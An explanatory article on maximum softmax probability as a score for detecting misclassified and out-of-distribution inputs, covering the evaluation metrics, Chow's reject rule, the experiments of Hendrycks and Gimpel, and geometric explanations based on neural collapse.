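# Maximum softmax probability as an out-of-distribution score, in classifiers and in text generation

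## What is maximum softmax probability, and what is it used to detect?

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the class probabilities that a classifier computes for an input. A classifier is a model that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "horse" for a photograph. Practitioners treat the MSP as a rough measure of confidence, and a low value as a warning that the input may be unlike the training data or that the label may be wrong. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the score for both purposes. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), research on detecting unfamiliar inputs started from that baseline.

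A warning like this is necessary because an ordinary classifier can't decline to answer. A food classifier that receives a selfie still returns the name of a dish. Developers usually assume that the inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. In practice, classifiers also receive inputs from outside that distribution.

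### From logits to a score

For an input $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes first computes $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, which makes every value positive and makes them sum to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_k \, p_k(x).$$

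The predicted label is the class with the largest logit, so the MSP is simply the probability of the predicted label.

Suppose a classifier with three classes (cat, dog, horse) gives a photograph the logits (4, 1, 0). The exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 58.32, so the MSP is 54.60 / 58.32 = 0.94. A second photograph has logits (2, 1, 0). Its exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so its MSP is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67. The classifier labels both photographs "cat" despite their different scores.

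The MSP depends on how far the largest logit is above the others, not on the overall level of the logits. Adding 100 to every logit multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by the same factor, so (104, 101, 100) also gives 0.94. The lowest possible MSP is $1/K$, when all logits are equal, but classifiers rarely come near it, even on inputs that belong to none of the classes. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, the exponential grows fast, so small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a lot.

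### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong labels

The score is used for two tasks. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Error detection identifies wrong predicted labels, whether or not the input is OOD. A classifier can label an OOD input correctly or an in-distribution input incorrectly, but the two tasks are easy to confuse because OOD inputs often get wrong labels.

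An input can move away from the training data and keep its correct label. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) zoomed in on an ostrich in a photograph from ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of images in 1,000 classes. The classifier still labelled it correctly, and its confidence fell only from about 100% to 98%. A pencil sketch of an ostrich would be a more drastic example. A classifier can also mislabel an input that resembles its training data, such as a handwritten 4 whose top nearly closes, so that it looks like a 9. Digits like that are part of the training distribution, and a classifier will get some of them wrong. If the classifier mislabels the 4, an error detector should flag it, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs should not. The MSP is used for both purposes, and a low value doesn't reveal which problem is present.

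How much detecting errors differs from detecting out-of-distribution inputs depends on what has changed. Under *covariate shift*, the look or style of the inputs changes but the correct labels stay the same. Formally, $P(x)$ differs from training but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. The classifier may well still label such an input correctly, so an input can be out-of-distribution without being an error. Under *semantic shift*, the inputs belong to classes that are absent from training. No label on the classifier's list is right, so every out-of-distribution input is also an error.

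*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes. A driving system may need to flag a bicycle because it belongs to an unknown category, and to flag nightfall, a covariate shift, because accuracy is likely to drop even though the categories are familiar. Papers define "OOD detection" differently, so their results can measure different things. Most of the literature uses the term only for detecting unknown categories, and counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution because a good classifier should handle them. The survey by Yang and colleagues allows for exceptions such as medical images, where the designers may want a model to refuse anything that departs from its training data. Other researchers count an input as out-of-distribution whenever the model gets it wrong, which makes OOD detection the same task as error detection.

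The line between the shifts is not always sharp. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give the example of a classifier whose only classes are "dog" and "vehicle". Strictly speaking, a cat is a new class, but the model may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is just an unusual animal.

Benchmarks also grade out-of-distribution (OOD) data by how hard they are to detect. *COOkeD* (2025) uses *near-OOD* for data with only a semantic shift and *far-OOD* for data that also have a large covariate shift. For a classifier of cats and dogs, snapshots of foxes would be near-OOD and X-ray scans of luggage would be far-OOD. Near-OOD data are harder to detect because they lack the covariate shift, which *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found a simple model of low-level image statistics could detect almost perfectly. A detector can therefore do very well on the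 X-rays without detecting anything about new classes.

### Thresholds, AUROC and calibration

Choosing a threshold $\tau$ turns the score into a detector, which accepts inputs that score at least $\tau$ as in-distribution and flags the rest. With $\tau = 0.8$, it accepts the photograph with an MSP of 0.94 and flags the one with 0.67. Raising the threshold flags more unfamiliar inputs but also more ordinary ones, so the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is in the application.

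To compare scores without settling that balance, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two in-distribution inputs (the positives) score 0.95 and 0.70, and two out-of-distribution inputs score 0.80 and 0.60. The in-distribution input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random scoring would give 50% on average, and perfect separation would give 100%. For error detection, correct predictions are the positives and wrong ones are the negatives.

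AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide how a score performs at the one threshold a user would choose. The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, so lower is better. Two scores with the same AUROC can have very different FPR95s. If a score ranks 90% of in-distribution inputs above every out-of-distribution input and the other 10% below all of them, its AUROC is 90%. Its FPR95 is 100%, because a threshold low enough to pass 95% of in-distribution inputs also passes every out-of-distribution input. If a score instead ranks 90% of out-of-distribution inputs below every in-distribution input and the other 10% above all of them, its AUROC is also 90%, but its FPR95 is 10%.

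Swapping which class counts as positive, and flipping the sign of the score to match, leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change the FPR95, so published FPR95 figures may not be comparable if they use different conventions. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) uses the reverse convention, in which a false positive is an ordinary input that the detector wrongly flags. Neither measure depends on how common out-of-distribution inputs are. If 100 inputs in 10,000 are out-of-distribution, a threshold that passes 95% of the ordinary ones raises 495 false alarms and at most 100 correct alarms.

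All of these measures evaluate ranking. They don't measure *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, such as whether an MSP of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right. A score can rank inputs very well and still be very poorly calibrated. The made-up example below gives the MSPs of two classifiers on six inputs, three of which each classifier labels correctly.

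| Input | Label correct? | MSP, classifier A | MSP, classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 | yes | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 4 | no | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 5 | no | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 6 | no | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Average MSP | | 0.965 | 0.50 |
| Share correct | | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC for errors | | 100% | 50% |

Classifier A is overconfident, with an average MSP of 96.5% and an accuracy of 50%, yet a threshold of 0.965 removes every error. Classifier B is perfectly calibrated on these inputs, but its score can't distinguish mistakes from correct predictions. This is how Hendrycks and Gimpel could report that a digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91% and still recommend the score as a detector. Yang and colleagues also note in their survey that calibration, in the usual sense, is a property of in-distribution data only. A score for detecting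 unfamiliar inputs needs to separate them from familiar ones, even if it no longer makes sense as a probability of being right.

### The reject option

The idea of holding back the least confident answers is much older than deep learning. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, studied machines that read characters and may reject a character instead of naming it. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then worked out a general relation between the rate of errors and the rate of rejections. What the field now calls Chow's rule is short: reject $x$ if

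$$\max_k P(y = k \mid x) < T,$$

and otherwise output the most probable class. Put the MSP in place of the true probability and this is the MSP detector. Narasimhan and colleagues treat the two as one rule with two names, one from each research community.

Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $c$. If the most probable class has probability $p$, answering has an average loss of $1 - p$, so rejecting has a lower loss exactly when $1 - p > c$, that is, when $p < 1 - c$. With $c = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.8. No other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of rejections, because this rule rejects the inputs with the highest chance of error.

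That proof assumes that the class probabilities are exactly right, but a trained network only estimates them. How much this matters depends on the kind of estimation error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. With a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the value is 0.88 or 0.96. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves more broadly that any score that puts inputs in the same order as their true expected loss is enough to build the optimal rule. Classifier A in the table would meet this condition despite its overconfidence, if its ordering held in general.

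A single rejection threshold can fail when errors in the estimated probabilities change how examples rank by confidence. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, describe a classifier that overestimates the probability of one class and underestimates that of another. A doubtful example from the overestimated class can then rank above a safer one from the other class, and no single threshold can correct this. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and tested it on satellite-style images of farmland in five crop and soil classes, where it gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at the same rejection rates. The size of the gain may be overstated, since they tuned the thresholds on the test data and five adjustable thresholds can fit a test set more closely than one, but the argument about ranking doesn't depend on the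 experiment.

All of this concerns errors on inputs from the training distribution. For unfamiliar inputs, Narasimhan and colleagues derive a different optimal rule, which is to reject $x$ when the ratio $P_{\text{out}}(x) / P_{\text{in}}(x)$ is large, meaning that $x$ is much more typical of the foreign distribution than of the training distribution. Chow's rule depends only on class probabilities, which don't appear in this ratio.

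Suppose a classifier has only the classes "cat" and "dog", and it receives a blurred photograph. Given the mix of images seen in deployment, the photograph is 99% likely to show an aeroplane, 0.9% likely to show a cat and 0.1% likely to show a dog. Restricted to the two known classes, the probabilities become 90% cat and 10% dog. These are the correct probabilities for an image that must show one or the other, so the premise of Chow's theorem holds. But the MSP of 0.9 exceeds a threshold of 0.8, so the classifier accepts the photograph and labels it a cat. Narasimhan and colleagues show that the MSP rule can be arbitrarily bad in settings like this. Chow's theorem therefore supports using MSP for error detection, provided the probability estimates are accurate, but it doesn't support using MSP for OOD detection, and any success there needs another explanation.

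### The softmax in a language model

A language model also uses a softmax to generate text. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens (words and pieces of words), typically tens of thousands or more. Given the text so far, the model computes one logit per token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random draw from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Every step is formally a classification, with the preceding text as the input and the vocabulary as the list of classes. Each step therefore has its own MSP, which is why the idea might carry over to text generation. Hendrycks and Gimpel already included a speech recogniser that builds sequences from softmax outputs. But the idea doesn't carry over exactly, because an answer may take hundreds of steps, and somebody has to decide how to combine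 their probabilities into one score. Semantic shift is also less clearly defined. A cat-and-dog classifier has no label for an aeroplane, but a vocabulary of word pieces can spell out an answer to nearly any question, including questions unlike anything in the training data.

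## What did Hendrycks and Gimpel test, and what did they find?

Before 2016, most of the published evidence suggested that softmax confidence means little on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly mutated images and kept those that raised a classifier's confidence in some class. In fewer than 50 rounds, it produced images that look like static to people but that a digit classifier labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. A larger classifier trained on ImageNet was harder to fool. Mutating single pixels for 20,000 rounds gave a median confidence of 21.59%, although a method that generates regular patterns reached 88.11% after 5,000. The algorithm had optimised all of these images to fool the classifier, so the results don't show how confident a classifier would be on ordinary unfamiliar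 inputs.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed 10,000 images of pure noise to a digit classifier. For 98.35% of them, it gave some digit a probability above 0.5, and its average confidence in those cases was 92.8%. They argued that models built from linear parts make more extreme predictions far from the training data than near it. If that held in general, the MSP would be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, the opposite of what a detector needs.

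Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, raised a different objection. They ran a digit classifier 100 times on the same image, each time with a random set of neurons switched off. For some images, the softmax output could be close to 1 and still vary across almost its whole range from run to run. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), a study of why the score works, quotes their complaint that people often mistake the softmax output for the model's confidence.

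### A claim about ranking

Hendrycks and Gimpel agreed that a softmax probability is misleading when viewed in isolation, and their experiments produced more examples of this. But they claimed that correctly classified examples tend to have a higher MSP than misclassified or out-of-distribution ones, even when all of the values are high.

For example, the digit classifier that averaged 91% confidence on random noise still had an AUROC of 90% for telling digits from noise, because most real digits scored even closer to 100%. The threshold has to be high to make use of that gap. Since the noise images had a mean MSP of 91%, a threshold of 0.5 would catch at most 18% of them.

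Misclassified images show the same pattern. In the first version of the paper, from October 2016, the digit classifier's mistakes had a mean MSP of 85%, compared with 63% for the mistakes of a classifier that sorted photographs into 100 classes. The digit mistakes were easier to catch because the correctly classified digits scored so much higher, although someone reading the MSPs as probabilities would expect the opposite. The paper showed that these gaps exist but did not explain why training produces them.

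### The experiments on images and text

The method required no special training and no separate model of which inputs are typical. For error detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel compared the MSPs of test examples that a classifier got right with the MSPs of those it got wrong. For OOD detection, they compared the MSPs of the test examples with those of examples from another dataset. Salehi and colleagues credit the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". They also point out that earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often used proprietary or low-quality data, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel reused public datasets, which made their test easy to repeat.

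The image classifiers were trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in 10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes). The text classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews, the subject of news stories and online discussions, and the parts of speech of words. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
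| Error detection | MNIST | 97% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 93% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 87% |
| | Film reviews, positive or negative | 82% |
| | Parts of speech in newswire | 96% |
| OOD detection | CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes (SUN) | 95% |
| | MNIST against letters in printed typefaces (notMNIST) | 85% |
| | Film reviews against product reviews | 95% |
| | 15 newsgroups against 5 held-out newsgroups | 75% |
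| | Newswire against tweets, parts of speech | 80% |
| | Newswire against weblogs, parts of speech | 61% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel rated 90% or more as excellent, 70% to 80% as fair and 60% to 70% as poor, though they called this rough scale debatable. By that scale, most of the results are good or excellent, and the weblog result is poor.

Because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare errors are, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), where precision is the share of flagged cases that are errors. Flagging at random gives an AUPR equal to the error rate. In the paper's first version, the digit classifier got 1.48% of its test images wrong, and the AUPR for errors was 44%. That is nearly thirty times the chance level, but averaged over the curve, the classifier had labelled more than half of the flagged digits correctly.

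The weak text results have different causes. The newsgroup experiment involved a semantic shift: the classifier learned 15 discussion topics and then received posts on five others. A similar experiment with news stories used 40 subjects for training and held out 12, and its AUROC was 95%, so new topics aren't always hard to detect. The weblog experiment involved a covariate shift, because the tags for nouns, verbs and so on apply to blogs as well as to newspapers. The tagger also scored each word separately, and many words are used the same way in both. Its mean confidence was 93% on weblogs and 81% on tweets, whose style is further from newswire.

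These results depend on the network as well as the score. In the paper's first version, a CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean confidence of 98% on Gaussian noise and an AUROC of 84%. Hendrycks and Gimpel kept the same formula for the score but used a larger network in the final version, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017. With that network, mean confidence on noise fell to 77% and the AUROC rose to 97%. For CIFAR-100 against scenes, the AUROC rose from 80% to 91%.

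Other summaries of the softmax output sometimes worked better than the maximum. In the first version, a score that measures how far the whole distribution is from uniform reached 93% on CIFAR-100 against noise, compared with 84% for the MSP. Unlike the maximum, this score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other 99 classes.

Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore advised other researchers to compute the MSP on their own classifiers and compare against those results rather than the published figures. The classifiers in the paper were small. The digit classifier had three layers of 256 neurons, and the film-review classifier was a linear model over averaged word vectors. In 2021, Salehi and colleagues still described the MSP as a general-purpose baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass".

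### The speech recogniser and the blank symbol

In one experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a recurrent network, which carries information along a sequence, to transcribe English recordings from the TIMIT corpus into sequences of phones, the individual sounds of speech. The network computed a softmax over the phones for each 25-millisecond frame of audio. Because of the training method, these softmax values meant something different from those in ordinary classification.

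That method was connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Graves, Fernández and colleagues (2006) developed it in *Connectionist Temporal Classification* for transcripts that list the sounds in order but not when each one occurs. CTC adds a "blank" output to the softmax, which stands for no label. The network labels every frame, and the software then merges repeated labels and deletes the blanks. If a dash stands for the blank, the frame labels "– a a – – b –" become the transcript "a b". Many frame sequences produce the same transcript, and training raises their total probability without favouring any one timing. Graves and colleagues observed that the phones appear as brief spikes between long stretches of confidently predicted blanks.

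Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2021), in *Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?*, later traced this pattern to how often blanks appear in the frame sequences allowed for a transcript. Suppose a recording has 100 frames and its transcript is a single phone. The phone can fill any unbroken run of frames, with blanks before and after, which allows 5,050 frame sequences. In these sequences, 66% of the labels are blanks, and the blank is the more common label at 90 of the 100 positions. Training therefore pushes a network that starts with equal probabilities towards the blank at most frames, whatever the audio contains.

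Training then amplifies the imbalance. With five frames, the blank makes up 53% of the labels in the possible sequences, but when Zeyer and colleagues simulated a minimal model with no access to the audio, its blank probability settled at 72%. A high blank probability can therefore come from the training method and carry no information about whether the recording is familiar.

A made-up example shows how the blank hid the signal. In a frame of clear speech, the blank has a logit of 8 and three phones have logits of 4, 1 and 0. The softmax gives the blank 0.98, which is the MSP. In a noisy frame, the blank logit is still 8 but the phone logits are 1, 1 and 0. The MSP is now 0.998, so the noisy frame appears more familiar than the clear one, even though the network can no longer tell the phones apart. If the softmax covers only the phones, the MSP is 0.94 for the clear frame and 0.42 for the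 noisy one.

Hendrycks and Gimpel made this correction and then tested the recogniser on recordings with added background noise. They used eight kinds, including car, restaurant and train noise, at 30% volume with the speech at full volume. People could still hear the speakers clearly, but the recogniser's edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct a transcript, more than doubled. The AUROC was between 98% and 100% for every kind of noise, 85% for recordings of Chinese speech, and 97% over all the unfamiliar sets combined.

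So the MSP could detect unfamiliar inputs to a sequence model, at least in this case, but the evidence has gaps. The paper gives no AUROC with the blank included, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It also doesn't specify whether or how the scores of single frames were combined into one score per recording. Hendrycks and Gimpel didn't test error detection for this model because a transcript can be wrong to any degree, whereas an image label is either right or wrong.

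### A network that noise barely affected

The results were very different for a second speech network, an ordinary classifier with three layers of 1,024 neurons that took in 11 consecutive frames and identified the phone in the middle one. Background noise raised its error rate only slightly, from 29.69% on the original test recordings to an average of 30.43% on the distorted ones. The MSP was also a much weaker detector here. Its AUROC averaged 80% over the eight kinds of noise and Chinese speech, ranging from 68% for restaurant noise to 94% for babble, the sound of many people talking at once.

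Hendrycks and Gimpel connected the two facts: because the noise barely degraded the classification, the softmax gave little useful warning of it. To check that the difference was detectable at all, they built what they called an abnormality module, in three steps:

1. They trained the classifier together with a decoder, an additional set of layers that tries to reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal activations.
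2. They froze both, so that later training couldn't alter the classifier.
3. They trained a small scoring network to tell clean training examples from deliberately noised ones, partly from the squared difference between each input and its reconstruction.

The module's average AUROC was 97%. On restaurant noise it reached 95%, compared with 68% for the MSP. It was trained with synthetic noise (white, pink and brown, which differ in how their energy is spread over frequencies), so it had not memorised the test sounds. On MNIST, a similar module trained on blurred, rotated and noised digits raised the average AUROC from 93% to 100%.

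The module's success shows that the noisy recordings differed detectably from the clean ones and that the MSP missed much of the difference. It doesn't show that reconstruction is a better basis for a score under equal conditions, because the module learned from examples of abnormal inputs and the MSP used none.

The MSP probably responds to inputs that confuse the classifier, rather than to any difference from the training data. It depends only on the class probabilities, so a change to the input that doesn't alter them can't affect it, even if the change is obvious to a listener. The weblog result is consistent with this, although the paper doesn't report the tagger's accuracy on weblogs. The comparison between the speech networks is suggestive but not controlled, because the networks differed in architecture and training method as well as in how much the noise harmed them. An AUROC of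 80% is also well above chance, so the probabilities must have shifted somewhat even where the error rate barely changed.

Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. A user who only wants phones recognized correctly has little reason to reject a noisy recording if the network does as well on it as on a clean one. But Hendrycks and Gimpel thought it may be important to know that an input is out-of-distribution even when it doesn't greatly confuse the network, and a high MSP doesn't show that an input is in-distribution.

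## Why does a classifier's confidence fall on unfamiliar inputs?

A score that falls only when an input is hard to assign to one class can still detect unfamiliar inputs, provided they are usually hard to assign. It isn't obvious why they would be, because the classifier is trained only on examples of its own classes. Its loss falls as it gives the correct class more probability, and low confidence on inputs from outside those classes doesn't reduce that loss. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu examined this question in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. In the earlier work they surveyed, softmax confidence had an AUROC of about 75% to 99%, well above chance, and methods designed for out-of-distribution detection typically added only 1 to 5 points.

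One explanation combines two side effects of ordinary training. The last layer arranges the classes so that a large region of low confidence lies between them. The deeper layers respond mainly to features that distinguish the known classes, so unfamiliar inputs tend to land in that region.

### Distance from the boundary

A deep classifier turns an input $x$ into a feature vector $h$, the activations of its last hidden layer. The final layer has one weight vector $w_k$ for each class and computes each logit as a dot product, $z_k = w_k \cdot h$. Most networks also add a small constant, called a bias, to each logit, but the formulas below omit it.

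Suppose there are two classes, and their weight vectors have length 1 and point in opposite directions. The decision boundary, where both classes get a probability of 0.5, is the flat surface halfway between them. A feature vector at distance $d$ from this boundary has logits $d$ and $-d$, so

$$\mathrm{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2d}}.$$

The MSP is 0.5 on the boundary, 0.88 at distance 1 and 0.998 at distance 3. The formula doesn't include distance from the training data. If the training images lie around $d = 2$, where the MSP is 0.98, an unfamiliar input at $d = 10$ gets a higher score than any of them, even though its feature vector is far from theirs.

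For two classes with opposite weights, Pearce and colleagues prove that the feature vectors flagged by a threshold on maximum softmax probability form a band along the decision boundary. An unfamiliar input outside this band is treated as familiar. A density estimator, which models where the training feature vectors lie, would flag anything outside their clusters.

The usual argument against softmax confidence, that it can be high far from the training data, looks decisive in small examples. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on inputs with only two coordinates, and points far from the training data fell into regions of high confidence. But when they trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on three classes of handwritten digits and gave it pictures of clothing, the clothing reliably fell into the low-confidence region. Both networks used the same softmax, so the difference must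 come from the layers that produce the feature vector.

### Length and angle

A dot product depends on the lengths of two vectors and on the angle between them. If $\theta_k$ is the angle between $h$ and $w_k$, then

$$z_k = \|w_k\| \, \|h\| \cos\theta_k.$$

The length of the feature vector, $\|h\|$, multiplies every logit, so it acts as an inverse temperature. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a number $T$ before the softmax, and a higher $T$ gives a flatter distribution. Halving the length of $h$ has the same effect as setting $T = 2$.

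The photograph with logits (4, 1, 0) had an MSP of 0.94. Halving its feature vector changes the logits to (2, 0.5, 0) and lowers the MSP to 0.74. At a quarter of the original length, the logits are (1, 0.25, 0) and the MSP is 0.54. As the length approaches zero, the MSP approaches its minimum of 1/3, though the predicted label stays the same throughout.

This holds for any arrangement of the weights. If class $i$ has the largest logit, dividing the softmax through by its exponential gives

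$$\mathrm{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-\|h\| \, (\|w_i\|\cos\theta_i - \|w_j\|\cos\theta_j)}}.$$

The differences in brackets are all non-negative because class $i$ has the largest logit. As $\|h\|$ shrinks, each exponential rises towards 1 and the MSP falls. A shorter feature vector in the same direction therefore gives lower confidence, unless the biases counteract this effect.

The effect of angle is less straightforward, because turning $h$ away from the predicted class's weight vector lowers that class's logit but also changes the others. Pearce and colleagues give an example with three weight vectors, (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The feature vector (1, 0) points along the last of these, so its largest cosine with a weight vector is 1, and its MSP is 0.665. Turning it to (0.9, −0.44) barely changes its length and lowers the largest cosine to 0.90, but the MSP rises to 0.700.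 The top logit falls by 0.10 and the runner-up by 0.44, so the gap between them grows.

Whether an unusual direction lowers confidence therefore depends on how the network has arranged its classes.

### How training spreads the classes

Training tends to arrange the weight vectors as evenly as possible, with equal lengths and the same angle between every pair. With three classes, they point 120 degrees apart.

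For $K$ classes, the angle follows from the fact that evenly spread vectors cancel out when added together. Give each vector a length of 1, and let $c$ be the cosine between any two of them. The squared length of their sum contains $K$ terms equal to 1, one for each vector with itself, and $K(K-1)$ terms equal to $c$. Since the sum is zero,

$$0 = K + K(K-1)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

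For 10 classes, $c$ is −0.11, so the angle between any two weight vectors is about 96 degrees. For 100 classes, $c$ is −0.01, and the vectors are almost at right angles. The arrangement needs at least $K-1$ feature dimensions, and most networks have many more.

Pearce and colleagues argue that this arrangement minimises the usual training loss with a penalty on large weights. Each class gets more probability when its examples form a tight cluster far from the other clusters, and if all the clusters must be equally far from the origin, spreading them evenly keeps them furthest apart. Their theorem assumes equally common classes, bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, and a network that can place those clusters anywhere. They also approximate the effect of a cluster's spread and use symmetry to justify the equal weight lengths. The theorem describes the best arrangement in this idealised setting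 but doesn't prove that training will reach it.

They therefore measured the last layers of trained networks: LeNets with two and five classes, ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a public copy of EfficientNetB0. The biases were small, the weight vectors had similar lengths, and the cosines between them clustered around $-1/(K-1)$. The match was looser with many classes, where related classes, such as dog breeds, shared features and had weight vectors that pointed in somewhat similar directions.

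Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, had found the same geometry from the other direction, by measuring it before anyone had a theory of what it meant for unfamiliar inputs. They trained 480 image classifiers, using three network designs and seven datasets, and kept going long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. Four regularities emerged, which they named *neural collapse*:

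- The feature vectors of each class gather ever more tightly around their average.
- After subtracting the overall average, the class averages approach equal lengths and equal angles, with cosines tending to $-1/(K-1)$.
- The weight vector of each class comes to point in the same direction as the class's average.
- The network increasingly picks whichever class has the nearest average.

These regularities were measured in experiments, and the theorems in the same paper show only that the last two follow from the first two, under assumptions about how the last layer is fitted. They don't explain why the feature vectors gather or spread out. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) reports that later theory has begun to address this with simplified models. It also stresses that the collapse is gradual and starts before the training error reaches zero. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*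 (2026) describes research on how the collapse depends on the loss, the optimisation process, and whether the network has more parameters than it needs to fit the data.

Neural collapse mostly describes training images, which limits what it can explain about the MSP. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images. New images of known classes remain scattered, so some of them also have low confidence, and any threshold has to be low enough to accept them. More importantly, the four regularities describe only where the features of known classes end up, so the features of an unfamiliar image could still be anywhere, including at a class average.

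### Why the even arrangement helps

When the class weight vectors are evenly arranged, much of the feature space gives low confidence. With 10 classes, the weight vectors span only nine dimensions. A ResNet18 has 512 features, so the other 503 dimensions don't affect the logits. A feature vector that lies entirely in those 503 dimensions has ten equal logits and an MSP of 0.1. If unfamiliar inputs had feature vectors in random directions, on average less than 2% of their squared length would lie in the nine dimensions that affect the logits. Real feature vectors aren't random, but this calculation shows how large the low-confidence region is, which a two-dimensional drawing can't show.

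Pearce and colleagues also claim that when the weights are evenly spread, a lower largest cosine means a lower MSP. This is certain with two classes, because the two cosines are always equal and opposite. For three classes and for very many classes, they prove it for a feature vector that turns from one weight vector towards others, or out of the space that the weight vectors occupy. These proofs don't show that, for any two inputs, the one with the lower largest cosine has the lower MSP.

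MSP depends on how far the best-matching class leads the others as well as on how closely it matches, so a feature vector with a lower largest cosine can have a higher MSP. This happens, for example, with three weight vectors of length 1 spread evenly in a plane and feature vectors of length 10. A feature vector halfway between two classes has cosines of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and its MSP is 0.50. One that tilts out of the plane, directly above a single weight vector, can have cosines of 0.45, −0.225 and −0.225, which give an MSP of 0.998.

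They also tested the arrangement by fixing the weight vectors of a LeNet's last layer in several patterns and training the remaining layers on three classes of handwritten digits. They used clothing images from Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar data. In one of the uneven patterns, the "sandwich", two weight vectors point in opposite directions and the third lies between them at right angles to both. Every network labelled about 99.5% of the test digits correctly, but only the network with evenly spread weights and the one free to learn its own had a high AUROC for detecting the clothing.

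This is stronger evidence than the histograms of trained weights, because the researchers changed the arrangement while keeping the task the same. The experiment also shows that classifiers with similar accuracy on familiar data can differ greatly in OOD detection. But it used one small network, three classes and one pair of datasets, with three runs of each pattern. The advantage might be smaller in a network with hundreds of classes, where the learned arrangement is less regular.

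### What the deep layers leave out

An even arrangement of the classes explains only part of the fall in confidence, and the rest depends on what happens before the last layer. The toy network with two-coordinate inputs had also learned well-spaced classes, but it was still confident far from its training data.

A convolutional network applies many small filters to an image. Each filter multiplies a patch of activations by a pattern of weights and adds up the results, so its output is largest when the patch matches the pattern. Filters in the early layers match generic patterns such as edges. Later ones respond to combinations of these patterns that help separate the training classes. A digit classifier might develop features for closed loops and vertical strokes, but training on digits does not favor a feature for sleeves.

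Pearce and colleagues describe a classifier network as a filter that keeps only the features that distinguish its classes. If the network was trained on digits, a picture of a shirt contains few of those features, so most of the activations are weak and the feature vector is short. If the shirt contains some of them, they will rarely occur in the same combination as in a digit, so the feature vector points in an unusual direction. Either effect can bring the input closer to the region where confidence is low.

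Measurements support this for ResNet18 networks trained on five image datasets. Unfamiliar images tended to have both shorter feature vectors and lower largest cosines than familiar images, though the two groups overlapped.

If filtering is the cause, depth should matter, because later filters cover more of the image and respond to more complete shapes. To test this, the researchers trained networks of different depths on either handwritten digits or clothing, and used the other dataset as the unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy soon stopped improving as they added layers, but the AUROC for OOD detection kept rising significantly. The extra layers seem to have made the features more specific to the task than accurate classification required.

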